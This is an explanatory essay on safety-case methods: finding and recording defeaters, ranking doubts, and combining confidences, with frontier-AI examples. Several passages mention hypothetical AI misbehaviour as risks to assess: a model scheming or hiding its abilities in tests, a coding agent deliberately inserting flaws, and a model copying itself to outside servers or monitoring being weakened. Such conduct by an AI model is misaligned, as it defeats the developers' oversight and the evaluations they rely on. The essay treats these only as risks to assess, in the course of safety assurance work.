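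There is little evidence that assigning some people to defend a safety case and others to attack it works as intended. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review that discovered a risk of inadvertent launch in a missile defence system. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe, but their fresh knowledge may have mattered just as much. Barrett and colleagues also cite a survey in which some experts said that safety cases could become a "box-checking exercise" without thorough external evaluation, but this is an opinion about what would help. A better test would plant known flaws in a safety case and count the flaws that defenders and attackers each report.

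Outside challenge still seems worth having, because it brings in people with different knowledge even if the biases never quite cancel.

### Can language models find defeaters?

A language model can produce objections in seconds and is not subject to release deadlines. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA looked for "any science behind the buzz" about using such models in safety cases. The experiments on defeaters are few and small, and all used models that are now old.

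In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 could rediscover defeaters that people had already written. They gave it one claim at a time, without examples or a description of the system, and told it to act as an expert safety analyst. The claims came from two safety cases, one for CERN's Large Hadron Collider (61 claims and 103 human defeaters) and one for a small drone's battery (6 claims and 20 human defeaters). The model fully matched more than half of the human defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17, or about 14%.

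The model struggled to identify doubts about a claim's assumptions. One CERN claim describes how the protection system reacts to the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts had questioned whether that was the right signal to monitor, but the model did not raise this doubt. When Gohar and Lutz requested more ideas about the drone, the model produced five new defeaters that they judged feasible, including interference from birds, which do attack drones. It also produced far-fetched ones, such as budget constraints. Gohar and Lutz did not report what share of the output was worth reading, and a model that listed every imaginable doubt would have scored well on their main measure.

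*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2023) reports a narrower test than its title suggests. The researchers asked the model 22 questions about the notation of eliminative argumentation, and two experts graded the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), giving an average of 1.40. But inventing a claim about a bridge and a matching defeater shows only that the model knows the format.

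In a follow-up thesis, *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*, Shahandashti (2024) ran GPT-4 Turbo on nine fragments of real safety cases. Two assessors rated how reasonable its defeaters were, again with lower scores being better. Without an example or any background on the system, the average was 4.72 ("unreasonable"). One worked example improved it to 2.94 ("moderately reasonable"), but adding background as well worsened it to 3.89. An automatic measure of how closely the output matched the known defeaters in meaning rose only from 0.63 to 0.64 when the example was added, so resemblance to a known list was evidently a poor guide to whether a doubt was reasonable.

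### Plausible doubts, or merely many?

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) examined whether engineers could use model-generated defeaters, adding to earlier results on 171 defeaters that GPT-4 produced for CERN's safety case and an automotive one. Reviewers checked whether each defeater said what was wrong, where in the argument, and why it mattered. About 52% were concrete on all three points, and about 5% could not be fixed. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while building safety cases and adopted about 32% of its suggestions. The model found some defeaters that people missed (about 30%) and missed some that people found (about 23%).

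GPT-4 produced many doubts, but the practitioners did not adopt most of them. The 52% is higher than the 32% because its criterion is easier to meet. A defeater can be precise about the fault and its location and still be wrong, or repeat a doubt the team has already answered. Other studies have used different criteria, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists informativeness, usefulness, coherence and reasonability among them.

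Viger argues that a model's mistakes in finding doubts are fairly harmless, because an invented doubt makes engineers too cautious rather than too confident. This holds if the engineers have time to read every doubt. Otherwise, reading the invented ones delays them in getting to the real ones.

There is a further difficulty, which is that experts disagree about which defeaters are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, went back to the scores that two reviewers had given GPT-4's defeaters. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

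κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the "why" part of the automotive defeaters, the reviewers gave the same score 42 of 75 times, or 56%. Both gave mostly top marks, so chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement, and kappa was −0.02. The highest kappa for any part of either case was 0.44.

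Gohar and Lutz's two raters reached an agreement score of 0.81, but they had the easier task of comparing the model's defeaters with an existing list. Shahandashti's assessors agreed closely about reasonableness, so experts will not always disagree this much. Even so, a figure such as "32% useful" may depend heavily on who was judging.

Rohlinger and colleagues suggest automating the judgement. They trained a classifier, mostly on defeaters that both reviewers had scored alike, and tried it on the disputed ones. For the CERN case, it gave 47 of 50 defeaters the top mark for "what" and 46 of 50 the top mark for "why". These scores are consistent, but they would do little to help a team with too many doubts to read decide which ones to reject.

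They also relay Graydon's objection that people now use "defeater" for hazards and failure conditions as well as for flaws in logic, so a generic search for defeaters may not replace proper safety analysis. The drone results fit this objection. Birds and a lost GPS signal are things that can go wrong on a flight, whereas the question about the 10 MHz signal concerned a flaw in the reasoning, which is the kind GPT-3.5 missed.

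Even the 2026 paper analyses GPT-4's output, so these hit rates are weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 would do. Newer models would probably do much better, especially if they could read the system's code and test logs. Better models would still leave open what counts as a good defeater, and reviewers may take longer to dismiss a fluent, detailed doubt than a clumsy one. An AI developer would also have to be careful about using its own model to criticise that model's safety case, since the model might share the faults it was looking for.

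### What to write down

Hawkins advises against deleting doubts once they have been answered, because a reader who cannot see the old challenges cannot tell whether anybody looked for them. As a compromise, a team can keep the history but hide it from the main diagram until somebody asks for it.

Teams have a reason to record fewer doubts than they should. In Assurance 2.0, as Barrett and colleagues describe it, a doubt (a "defeater") that nobody has confirmed or refuted leaves the claim it targets "unsupported", along with every claim above it, up to the top claim. A team that records a doubt therefore leaves its top claim unsupported until it can answer the doubt, and it can avoid this by not recording the doubt at all.

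Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for each doubt. They surveyed 46 papers, mostly on safety cases but also on related kinds of documentation such as the "model cards" that describe AI models. From these they derived 16 criteria for a good record, under five headings:

- **Provenance (3 criteria):** how the team found the doubt, what prompted it, and which version of the system it concerned.
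- **Auditability (2):** who contributed, with what expertise, and who challenged what.
- **Justification and scope (5):** why the team took the doubt seriously or dismissed it, the assumptions behind it, its severity and likelihood, the conditions in which it applies, and the component it affects.
- **Mitigation (4):** the response and its limits, how reliable it is, what risk remains, and what should make the team look again.
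- **Dialectic reasoning (2):** the exchange of challenges and replies, including rejected ones, and how the decision changed over time.

The card arranges these under the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. The fields for rationale and assumptions matter most for judging plausibility later. One sample card concerns a drone that combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. Its safety case treated the number of sensors as a safeguard, but combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors. The card states the underlying assumption that sensor noise is the same in every environment. The test flights took place in the Arizona desert, so an engineer who later wants to fly the drone along a foggy coast can see what to check.

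The same card rates the severity as moderate to high because evasive manoeuvres came more than 1.5 seconds late, in breach of a two-second limit. A delay of more than 1.5 seconds does not obviously breach that limit, so a reviewer can ask for an explanation.

### A card for the detection claim

A short card for the main doubt about detection in the seven-day argument could look like this. The entries, like the argument, are illustrative.

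| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected claim | Monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day |
| Defeater | A new type of attack goes unnoticed for longer than a day |
| Source | Team review, drawing on past attacks that stayed hidden for long periods |
| Rationale | Attackers try to avoid detection. The monitoring relies on criminals' online chat and on reports from companies' security teams, so it misses attacks that nobody has discussed or noticed |
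| Assumption | Attackers who use the AI model will hide at least as well as earlier attackers did |
| Severity | High. Revision and shutdown take 6 days, so detection after 30 days makes the total 36 |
| Likelihood | Likely, judging by past attacks. No numerical estimate yet |
| Response | Add independent sources of detection, or weaken the claim |
| Remaining risk | Some attacks may never come to light |
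| Look again when | An attack surfaces more than a day after it began, a source of monitoring is lost, or the developer releases a stronger model |
| Status | Open |

Somebody who thinks "likely" is too pessimistic can now point to the assumption they dispute. For example, they might argue that criminals who rely on an AI model are less skilled than earlier attackers and hide less well, and the team can look for evidence on that. The entry for remaining risk also separates the doubt about attacks that people notice late from the doubt about attacks that nobody notices, which is useful because faster monitoring helps only with the first.

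The short card has separate lines for likelihood and when to re-evaluate. In the full template, likelihood shares a field with severity, and when to re-evaluate comes under monitoring and mitigation, so a hurried author could easily omit both. The full template also has about two dozen fields, so a team would have to fill in more than 4,000 entries for the 171 defeaters that GPT-4 generated. The team would need to rank the doubts first and use full cards only for the serious ones.

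Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two case studies, the drone and a circuit made of DNA, and have published twelve more cards as examples. They wrote the cards themselves and leave user trials to future work, so it is still unknown whether the cards help other people judge doubts better. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills in careful cards for minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones. Because the cards show only the doubts a team has recorded, a reviewer has to search independently for others, or go further and build a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

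## How are doubts ranked by plausibility, severity and effort?

A team that has recorded its doubts must decide which to work on first and which to accept. Assurance 2.0 starts from a logical rule in which a doubt's plausibility and severity make no difference. The team considers both later, when it decides what it can accept.

### All open doubts count the same

Bloomfield and colleagues mark every claim as true, false or unsupported. A claim normally counts as true only if everything beneath it does. An open defeater, which nobody has refuted or accepted, therefore leaves its target and every claim above it unsupported.

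Suppose a reviewer of the seven-day argument writes that a solar storm might cut the company's communications on the day it has to take the model offline. The shutdown sub-claim becomes unsupported, and so do the seven-day claim and the top claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, even if everyone agrees that the chance is one in a million. A note reading "I think there's something wrong here" would have the same effect.

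The value is "unsupported" rather than "false" because a defeater may cast doubt on a claim without disproving it. A team can use the rule to find where its argument is unfinished, but not to decide where to start.

A team can close a defeater in three ways:

- **Refute it.** The team shows that the defeater is false, for example because staff can switch off the servers on site without any outside communications.
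- **Change something.** If the defeater is true, the team can change the system by installing such a switch, or change the argument by making a more modest claim.
- **Accept it as a residual doubt.** The team leaves the defeater standing and justifies the risk in writing.

A low probability doesn't refute a defeater, because the defeater could still be true, and it doesn't repair a flaw. Plausibility formally enters only with the third option, which requires the team to ask how likely the defeater is and how much harm it could do. The solar storm would probably fall under this option, unless a switch is too cheap to be worth debating.

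In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) distinguish between a reasoning step that is right but poorly justified and one that may be wrong. They think a team can accept the first kind of doubt but must investigate and eliminate the second, because correcting a wrong step may force changes to the steps around it.

### Significant, minor and negligible

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by risk, which they define as likelihood multiplied by consequences. They use three levels:

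| Level | Meaning | What the team must do |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | The doubt poses a risk above the threshold for concern by itself | Eliminate or reduce it |
| Minor | The doubt is below the threshold by itself, but many like it could exceed the threshold together | Monitor the total |
| Negligible | All the doubts of this kind are below the threshold even when added together | Record it |

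A team can leave minor doubts in a finished safety case only if they are "manageable", meaning their combined risk stays below the threshold.

To see why the total matters, imagine a case with forty minor doubts. Each has a 0.1% chance of being true, any one of them would make the top claim false, and the harm would be the same each time. The team has set its threshold at 1%. Each doubt passes easily, with a tenth of the permitted risk, but together they can reach:

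40 × 0.1% = 4%

The 4% figure is an upper limit. If the doubts are independent, the chance that at least one is true is about 3.9%. It could be as low as 0.1% if they all have the same cause and are always true together. A team that doesn't know how the doubts are related has to assume 4%, so it must either keep at most ten of the forty doubts or make them less likely.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar limit for a whole safety case. If every step follows and every premise is justified, the top claim is true. It can therefore be false only if something is wrong with the argument, and so:

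P(top claim is false) ≤ P(gaps in the reasoning) + P(doubts about evidence) + P(doubts about the justification of steps)

The reasoning in a safety case might leave out the possibility of three simultaneous faults in a system built to survive two. Doubts about evidence include small, systematic ones that are easy to overlook. For example, engineers may use a program to search for bugs and then have people check the warnings it cannot settle. One mistaken check may leave a bug that hardly ever matters, but thousands of mistaken checks could leave enough bugs to cause frequent failures. The team would then need a better program or a second method of analysis.

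The vision system of a self-driving car has a similar problem, since it may misread scenes for many different reasons, each rare. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the total number of errors can be high, but that a misread frame may do no harm if the car reads the frames before and after it correctly. The team therefore has to add up the risks the errors pose, not just the errors.

The test of manageability has a loophole because Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to a *category* of minor doubts. A team could sort the forty doubts into five categories of eight. Each category would then total 0.8%, which is under the threshold, but the total for the whole case could still be up to 4%. The inequality above closes the loophole if the team compares the overall sum with the threshold.

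The harder problem is estimating the risks at all. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that experts make their best effort for now and hope to use historical data later. Barrett and colleagues found no method for this step in Assurance 2.0 when they tried to apply it to the seven-day argument. They also found that the estimate is difficult in principle. The developer relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee novel attacks, but accepting a doubt about the monitoring requires someone to estimate how likely those attacks are and how much damage they would do. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, so that the system's safety depends less on predicting the threats it will face.

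### Accepted doubts drop out of the verdict

Assurance 2.0 gives a residual doubt the value "false" once a team has accepted it, the same value it gives a refuted defeater. The logical assessment therefore cannot distinguish accepted doubts from disproved ones, and a reader has to check the written justification to tell them apart.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it looks odd to say "we achieve confidence in the absence of faults by ignoring the remaining doubts". They ignore these doubts both when judging whether the argument is sound and when calculating a probability for the top claim. They justify this by saying that the team has already judged the risk from these doubts to be insignificant. They also insist that accepting a doubt must be a conscious decision, recorded in the safety case.

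The defence is reasonable because soundness is a yes-or-no verdict, and hardly any safety case would pass if accepted doubts counted against it. But the defence depends on accurate risk estimates, and it can mislead readers who see only the result. For example, a board might hear that the team is 95% confident in its top claim, but not that the team has accepted forty doubts. Those doubts could total as much as 4%, which would lower the confidence to 91%. The simplest remedy is to report the total residual doubt next to the verdict.

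A safety case that accepts a doubt must also explain why. Listing known weaknesses is more honest than omitting them, but it does not complete the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) examined a case whose developer had listed several defeaters, called them important, and said that the argument would hold for the near future anyway. The reviewers assumed that the developer had accepted the risks, but they found neither an estimate of those risks nor an explanation of why they were acceptable.

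### How high should the bar be?

The 1% threshold in the example was arbitrary. A real threshold should depend on the system's criticality, which is how much rigour its safety case needs. Criticality usually depends on how severe the harm could be, how exposed people are to it, and whether anyone could control the situation once it started to go wrong.

Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, carmakers grade hazards by severity, exposure and controllability. Severity ranges from no injury to death. Exposure is how often a vehicle is in a situation where the fault could hurt someone, and controllability is whether drivers and others could still avoid the harm. The grades combine into a level from A to D, and a hazard below A needs only ordinary quality management. Only a hazard with the worst grade on all three scales reaches D. A fault that could kill and that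 drivers could not control is only level A if the situation in which it could hurt someone is very rare.

The aviation guidelines DO-178C grade software mainly by how severe the effects of its failure would be. Only 26 of their 71 objectives apply to software whose failure would have minor effects. Engineers don't have to estimate how likely the software is to contain a fault, which is sensible because they would struggle to do so. The amount of work depends on the possible harm, which they can usually judge earlier and more reliably.

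A team can save money at lower levels. Bloomfield and colleagues mention collecting less or cheaper evidence, or building a simpler system with fewer backups. Parts of the same system can also have different levels. If a barrier inside an aircraft's computer stops faults from spreading, engineers can demand the most confidence in the barrier and less in some of the programs it separates. An AI developer could similarly demand more confidence in the sandbox that confines an AI agent than in the agent.

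The same doubt can change level when the setting changes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. One worry is that the agent might deliberately insert a flaw that reviewers miss. If the agent wrote only the company's lunch menu app, a 0.1% chance of this might well be minor. For the robots, with a threshold of perhaps 0.01%, the same chance would be significant.

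In the seven-day argument, the severity is losses that could reach a billion dollars or more, and exposure depends on how many attackers can use the model. The seven-day claim is about controllability, which depends on how quickly the company can detect an attack and take the model offline. If that claim is weak, the system is harder to control and its criticality rises, so the team should accept fewer doubts about the claim. A team therefore has to revisit the criticality it set at the start.

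Frontier AI has no agreed scale of this kind. The car standard would be a poor substitute, because its severity grades stop at fatal injuries, so one death and a thousand would get the same grade. Judgements also go out of date. In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues thought it reasonable to place cyber misuse towards the lower end of criticality, but that would be hard to defend for the much more capable models of late 2026. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case applied all three factors to a model in use inside the company and arrived at a high rating.

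### Which doubt comes first?

A team can use criticality to decide how much risk to accept, but not which doubts to address first. Under the strict rule, the team has to deal with every doubt eventually, but Barrett and colleagues give two reasons why the order still matters. A team that finds a fatal flaw early wastes less work on the rest of the argument. If the system is already in use, finding the flaw early also reduces the time people are exposed to the danger.

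They propose three steps:

1. Start with doubts about the logic of the argument. One example is the gap between the claim of "no risk" from novel attacks and the billion-dollar limit beneath it, which better monitoring data would not close.
2. Next, take the doubts that would force the largest changes to the argument or the system if they were true. Large changes can make earlier tests worthless, so it is better to discover the need for them before running the tests.
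3. Give each remaining doubt a score, and start with the highest.

The score has three ingredients, each between 0 and 1. *Probability* is the chance that the doubt turns out to be true. *Impact* is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if the team refuted the doubt. *Effort* is a rough judgement of how much work it would take to find out. With equal weights, the formula is:

score = (probability + impact) / effort

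Barrett and colleagues apply it to two doubts about the seven-day claim, using made-up numbers. The first doubt is that novel attacks may go undetected for weeks, and the second is that managers under pressure may not follow the shutdown protocol. They multiply the confidence in each part of the claim to get a starting confidence of 0.17. Refuting the first doubt would raise this to 0.25, and refuting the second would raise it to 0.20.

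| | Late detection | Ignored protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = **1.38** | (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = **0.85** |

The team should therefore investigate late detection first. This seems right, since that doubt is more likely to be true, matters more and takes less work to check. But any sensible formula would give the same answer, so the example is not much of a test of this one.

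### Problems with the score

The formula adds probability to impact, and the probabilities in the example are about ten or twenty times as large as the impacts, so impact hardly affects the result. If refuting either doubt made no difference to confidence, the scores would still be 1.25 and 0.81. A doubt that is almost certainly true but unimportant can easily rank above an unlikely one that the whole argument depends on.

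Multiplying the two is better:

- Late detection: 0.75 × 0.08 / 0.6 = 0.10
- Ignored protocol: 0.65 × 0.03 / 0.8 = 0.024

The order stays the same, but late detection now scores about four times as high, up from 1.6 times. A doubt with no impact would also score zero, as it should.

Multiplication has a problem of its own, because impact, as Barrett and colleagues define it, ought to include the probability already. If *p* is the probability that the doubt is true, the ordinary rules of probability give:

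rise in confidence if refuted = *p* × (confidence if the doubt is false − confidence if it is true)

Refuting a doubt that nobody believed adds almost nothing to confidence, however much depends on it. A consistent estimate of a doubt's impact therefore already includes its probability *p*, and multiplying by *p* again counts the probability twice. A team with consistent estimates can divide impact by effort, which gives 0.13 for late detection and 0.04 for the ignored protocol.

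The made-up numbers are not consistent in this way. They include a 75% chance that the doubt about late detection is true, but also 60% confidence that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. Anyone who believed the first figure could hardly have more than 25% confidence in the second claim. The inconsistency is harmless in an illustration, but a real team could make the same mistake if different people filled in different columns.

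The choice of formula matters most for unlikely doubts with large effects. One defeater that Goemans and colleagues list for their template is that a model might scheme, or secretly work towards goals its developers did not intend, and so resist attempts to bring out its abilities in tests. When Barrett and colleagues asked a panel of language models to estimate the probabilities of eight defeaters, the estimates were 19% for scheming and between 62% and 73% for the others.

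Suppose that scheming would reduce confidence in the case by 0.8 if it were real, because the test results would mean very little, while some other doubt at 70% would reduce it by only 0.05. Both take the same effort to check. The table leaves effort out:

| Method | Scheming | Other doubt | Which comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability + impact | 0.19 + 0.15 = 0.34 | 0.70 + 0.035 = 0.74 | Other doubt |
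| Probability × impact | 0.19 × 0.15 = 0.029 | 0.70 × 0.035 = 0.025 | Scheming, narrowly |
| Impact alone | 0.15 | 0.035 | Scheming, by a factor of four |

Barrett and colleagues know that impact is small compared with probability in their example. They let a team weight each factor and recommend checking how much the ranking changes with the weights. In their example, giving impact five times the weight of probability would put scheming first. But a team could choose weights that produce the ranking it wants, so it should at least fix them before it sees the scores, as Barrett and colleagues propose.

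They also want a team with few resources to be able to give effort more weight, but the weight in their formula doesn't affect the ranking. It multiplies the effort for every doubt, so doubling it halves every score. To make effort count for more, the team would have to change the formula, for example by squaring the effort.

Dividing by effort makes sense when a team wants to address as many doubts as possible. But it also moves the doubts that take the most effort toward the end of the list. If they are still open at the release date, the team will be tempted to accept them as residual doubts because there is no time left, rather than because the risk is small. One precaution is to reserve some time for the most important doubts, however much effort they take.

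### Unlikely but catastrophic doubts

None of these formulas includes severity. Impact measures confidence in the claim, not the harm that would follow if the claim were false. Two doubts can have the same impact even if one could lead to a million dollars in losses and the other to thousands of deaths.

Multiplying by the harm as well makes the ranking unstable. A 10% chance of ten deaths amounts to one expected death. A one in 10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths amounts to ten, so it should come first. But if the chance is really one in ten million, the expected deaths fall to 0.01, and the doubt drops far down the list. Nobody can reliably distinguish between those two probabilities for something that has never happened.

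The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's case rated the plausibility of six ways in which a misaligned model inside the company could cause severe harm, and gave their reasons in words. They did not multiply plausibility by severity. They rated disabling the safeguards on other AI systems highest, at medium to high. They rated helping to produce a biological weapon low, but called it "most speculative but highest consequence". Keeping the two judgements separate prevents a low probability from hiding a terrible outcome, though it doesn't settle how much effort to spend on the biological weapon risk.

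A team could deal with this by adding severity to the first two steps of Barrett and colleagues' method. A person would review any doubt that could lead to a catastrophe before anyone calculated a score. The doubt would count as significant until somebody gave a good reason to believe the probability was low enough. People with enough imagination can make almost any doubt sound catastrophic, so the team could ask for a specific sequence of events from the doubt to the disaster, which would remove many of the weaker candidates.

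Such a sequence is also useful because different disasters often begin in the same way. The reviewers found that several of their scenarios could start with a model copying itself to servers outside the company, or with somebody weakening the monitoring. The more plausible scenarios alone justify work on preventing those events, and the same work gives some protection against the speculative ones with no extra effort. The team can then guard against an unlikely catastrophe without first agreeing on its probability.

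### Doubts that depend on one another

Barrett and colleagues' score treats each doubt as if it were independent of the rest. They acknowledge that this is often wrong, and describe several kinds of dependence. All of them could occur in the seven-day argument:

- **Probability.** A company that spends too little on monitoring may also be reluctant to shut down a profitable model. Evidence for one doubt then makes the other more likely.
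- **Effort.** One realistic rehearsal could test both whether the staff can cope and whether managers follow the protocol, so investigating the two doubts together costs little more than investigating one.
- **Impact.** If attacks really do go undetected for weeks, the developer might respond by removing the model's ability to help with them. It would then matter much less whether managers followed the shutdown protocol.

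Ignoring dependence is especially risky when a safety case relies on backups. Suppose the company has two monitoring systems, each with a 10% chance of missing an attack. If they fail independently, both miss it 1% of the time. Making one system perfect would then improve detection by only one percentage point, so doubts about either system would rank low. But if both rely on the same security firms' reports, they may fail together, and the chance of missing the attack could be as high as 10%. Whether the two systems are really separate is therefore the more important doubt, but a team that reviewed them one at a time may not have listed it.

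Barrett and colleagues leave a method for dependent doubts to future work. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, have since proposed a way to calculate confidence that treats sub-claims differently depending on how independent and diverse they are. A team can start without new mathematics by looking for doubts that share a cause and ranking that cause as a single doubt. In the seven-day argument, slow detection, late revision and a delayed shutdown might each look tolerable alone, but their common cause, reliance on the same staff, would rank much higher.

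## How do many doubts combine into one level of confidence?

A team that has found and ranked its doubts still has to tell a board or regulator how confident it is in the top claim. Its estimates usually concern parts of the argument, such as one rehearsal or one side-claim, so someone has to combine them. The result can depend as much on the method used to combine them as on the estimates themselves.

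### Two simple rules

Suppose that a claim is true whenever two parts, A and B, are both true. The ordinary rules of probability give:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, if A is true)

If A and B are independent, the truth of A makes no difference to the probability of B, so the team can simply multiply its confidence in A by its confidence in B. For *n* independent parts with confidences c₁ to cₙ, the product rule is:

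confidence in the claim = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

The other rule, the sum of doubts, starts from failure. The doubt in a part is 1 minus the confidence in it. The claim can be false only if at least one part is false, and the chance of that is never more than the separate chances added together:

doubt in the claim ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

As with the forty minor doubts, the sum is an upper limit, and the true doubt is smaller if several parts can fail together. Barrett and colleagues write that this rule also assumes independence, but the limit holds whether or not the parts are independent.

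Both rules assume that the argument has no gaps. With 90% confidence in each of two parts, multiplying the confidences gives 81%, while adding the doubts gives a minimum of 80%. The two results differ more as the doubts grow.

### The seven-day claim in numbers

Barrett and colleagues' made-up confidence figures for the seven parts of the seven-day argument are:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Side-claim | Product |
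|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shutdown within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| No delay between these activities | – | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The product rule gives the 17% that was the starting point for ranking the doubts:

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.80 = 0.17

The seven doubts add up to more than 1:

0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5

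The seven doubts add up to at least 1, the maximum possible doubt, so summing them gives a confidence of zero. This means that the seven figures do not guarantee any confidence in the claim, not that the claim is false. The true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 60%, the confidence in the weakest part, depending on how the possible failures are related.

When every part has to succeed, multiplying the separate chances of success gives too pessimistic a result if the parts share a cause of failure, provided that the separate figures are right. Suppose that two teams each finish on time in 80% of weeks. If their bad weeks are unrelated, both finish on time in 64% of weeks. If the same people do both jobs and the same bad weeks delay both, the figure is 80%. Sharing staff may also lower the separate figures, however, if people are overworked.

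### Small doubts in large arguments

The inputs in this example are low, but much better ones would not help as much as one might expect. Barrett and colleagues calculated how confident the developer would have to be in each of the seven parts to reach 95% overall, if all seven deserved the same confidence *p*:

- Product: *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* = 0.9927
- Sum of doubts: 7 × (1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* = 0.9929

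Either way, each part needs about 99.3% confidence. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure that monitoring will notice a new kind of attack. The seven parts are also only a small piece of a safety case. In a case with 500 such parts, each would need about 99.99%.

In 2022, Bloomfield and Rushby showed the same effect over several levels of an argument. They supposed that every claim rests on three sub-claims and a side-claim, and that confidence at the very bottom is 0.99. Multiplying four figures at each level, and rounding as they went, they got:

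| Level above the bottom | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.07 |

The top claim of this argument depends on 256 items, and a 1% doubt about each leaves almost no confidence in the claim. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives zero confidence at the fourth level.

Bloomfield and Rushby asked how modern aircraft can be so safe if calculations like this give so little confidence in them. Part of their answer is that the calculation leaves out what happens after a fault. A flight control system, like the self-driving car that misreads a single frame, can often correct a rare error within a few cycles, and backup systems may keep the error from having any effect.

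### Why a more thorough case can score lower

Under both rules, any additional claim that is open to doubt lowers the total confidence. Barrett and colleagues point out that thorough safety cases will therefore tend to get lower scores. In their example, if the developer deletes the side-claim that there is no delay between the activities, confidence in the seven-day claim rises from 17% to 22%, even though a delay is still possible.

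More steps can also justify more confidence. For the least critical aircraft software, engineers may argue directly from the code to the high-level requirements. For more critical software, they must add a level of detailed requirements in between. This introduces another step that could be wrong, but it makes each step small enough to check properly.

Suppose engineers have 90% confidence in one large step, or 97% in each of two small steps that replace it. The longer argument scores 94% (0.97 × 0.97) and deserves its higher score. The shorter argument would score higher only if someone overrated the large step, for example by also giving it 97%. When a thorough case scores lower than a simpler one, someone has often overrated the steps in the simpler case.

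Bloomfield and Rushby's correction lets a team multiply the result of a step by a factor for how well it has justified the step, or replace the calculated figure by hand. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments hard to reproduce. They suggest limiting the adjustments, or at least requiring written reasons. Some limit seems necessary, since a factor of about 5.5 would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 17% to 95%.

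### Different arguments need different rules

By late 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either rule for general use, mainly because both largely ignore why an argument has several sub-claims. The sub-claims might cover different hazards, for example, or give separate reasons to believe the same thing.

Their new method uses a different calculation for each kind of argument. The table applies the options to three sub-claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

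| How the sub-claims are related | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, and all are necessary | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 55% |
| Independent, and all are necessary | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| Each builds on the ones before it | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| They cover 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk | Weighted average | 87% |
| Each supports the whole claim, but for the same reasons | The highest of the three | 90% |
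| Each supports the whole claim, for independent reasons | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 99.7% |

In the third row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the confidences in the later sub-claims, given that the earlier ones are true. The result for a whole step also has to be multiplied by the confidence in its side-claim.

The seven-day claim belongs in the third row. The developer has five days for revision after detection, so the estimate for revision already assumes detection. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the product is exact here, but this holds only if whoever made the estimates meant the one for revision to assume detection.

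The weighted average is more questionable. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a system with two hazards, where 60% of the risk comes from hazard A alone, 30% from hazard B alone and 10% from everything else. Confidence in the three corresponding sub-claims is 90%, 95% and 80%, which gives a weighted average of 90.5%.

The average is a sensible estimate of how likely the system is to cope with a dangerous situation picked at random from this mix. But a model with millions of users will meet all of these situations, and confidence that it copes with all of them cannot exceed 80%, the lowest of the three figures. A developer who wants to use the average should therefore check that the top claim is about a typical situation, not all of them.

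A motivated author can also improve the result by choosing a different row of the table. The same three estimates can produce anything from 55% to 99.7%, depending on the row, so a reviewer should check the choice of row before the estimates.

### Independent lines of argument

The last row of the table describes what engineers call a multi-legged argument, in which two or more separate lines of argument support the same claim. If the lines are independent, the team can multiply the doubts instead of the confidences. Two lines that each deserve 90% confidence then give 99%:

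1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99

Suppose that the lines are two sets of tests, written by different teams, and that a model fails both. Each result gives the developer 90% confidence that the model is too weak to devise new cyberattacks. But a model that deliberately hides its abilities might do so in both sets of tests. If there is a 5% chance of a flaw like this, which would make both lines worthless, the confidence drops to about 94%:

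0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94

In this calculation, the 90% is the confidence in each line assuming there is no shared flaw. If the 90% already allows for the flaw, the answer is closer to 95%.

More tests of the same kind would hardly help. A third set at 90% would raise the result from 94.1% to 94.9%, and no number of further sets could raise it above 95%. Halving the chance of the shared flaw would raise the result to 96.5% with only the two existing sets. A developer with two good lines of argument should therefore usually look for what they have in common before adding a third.

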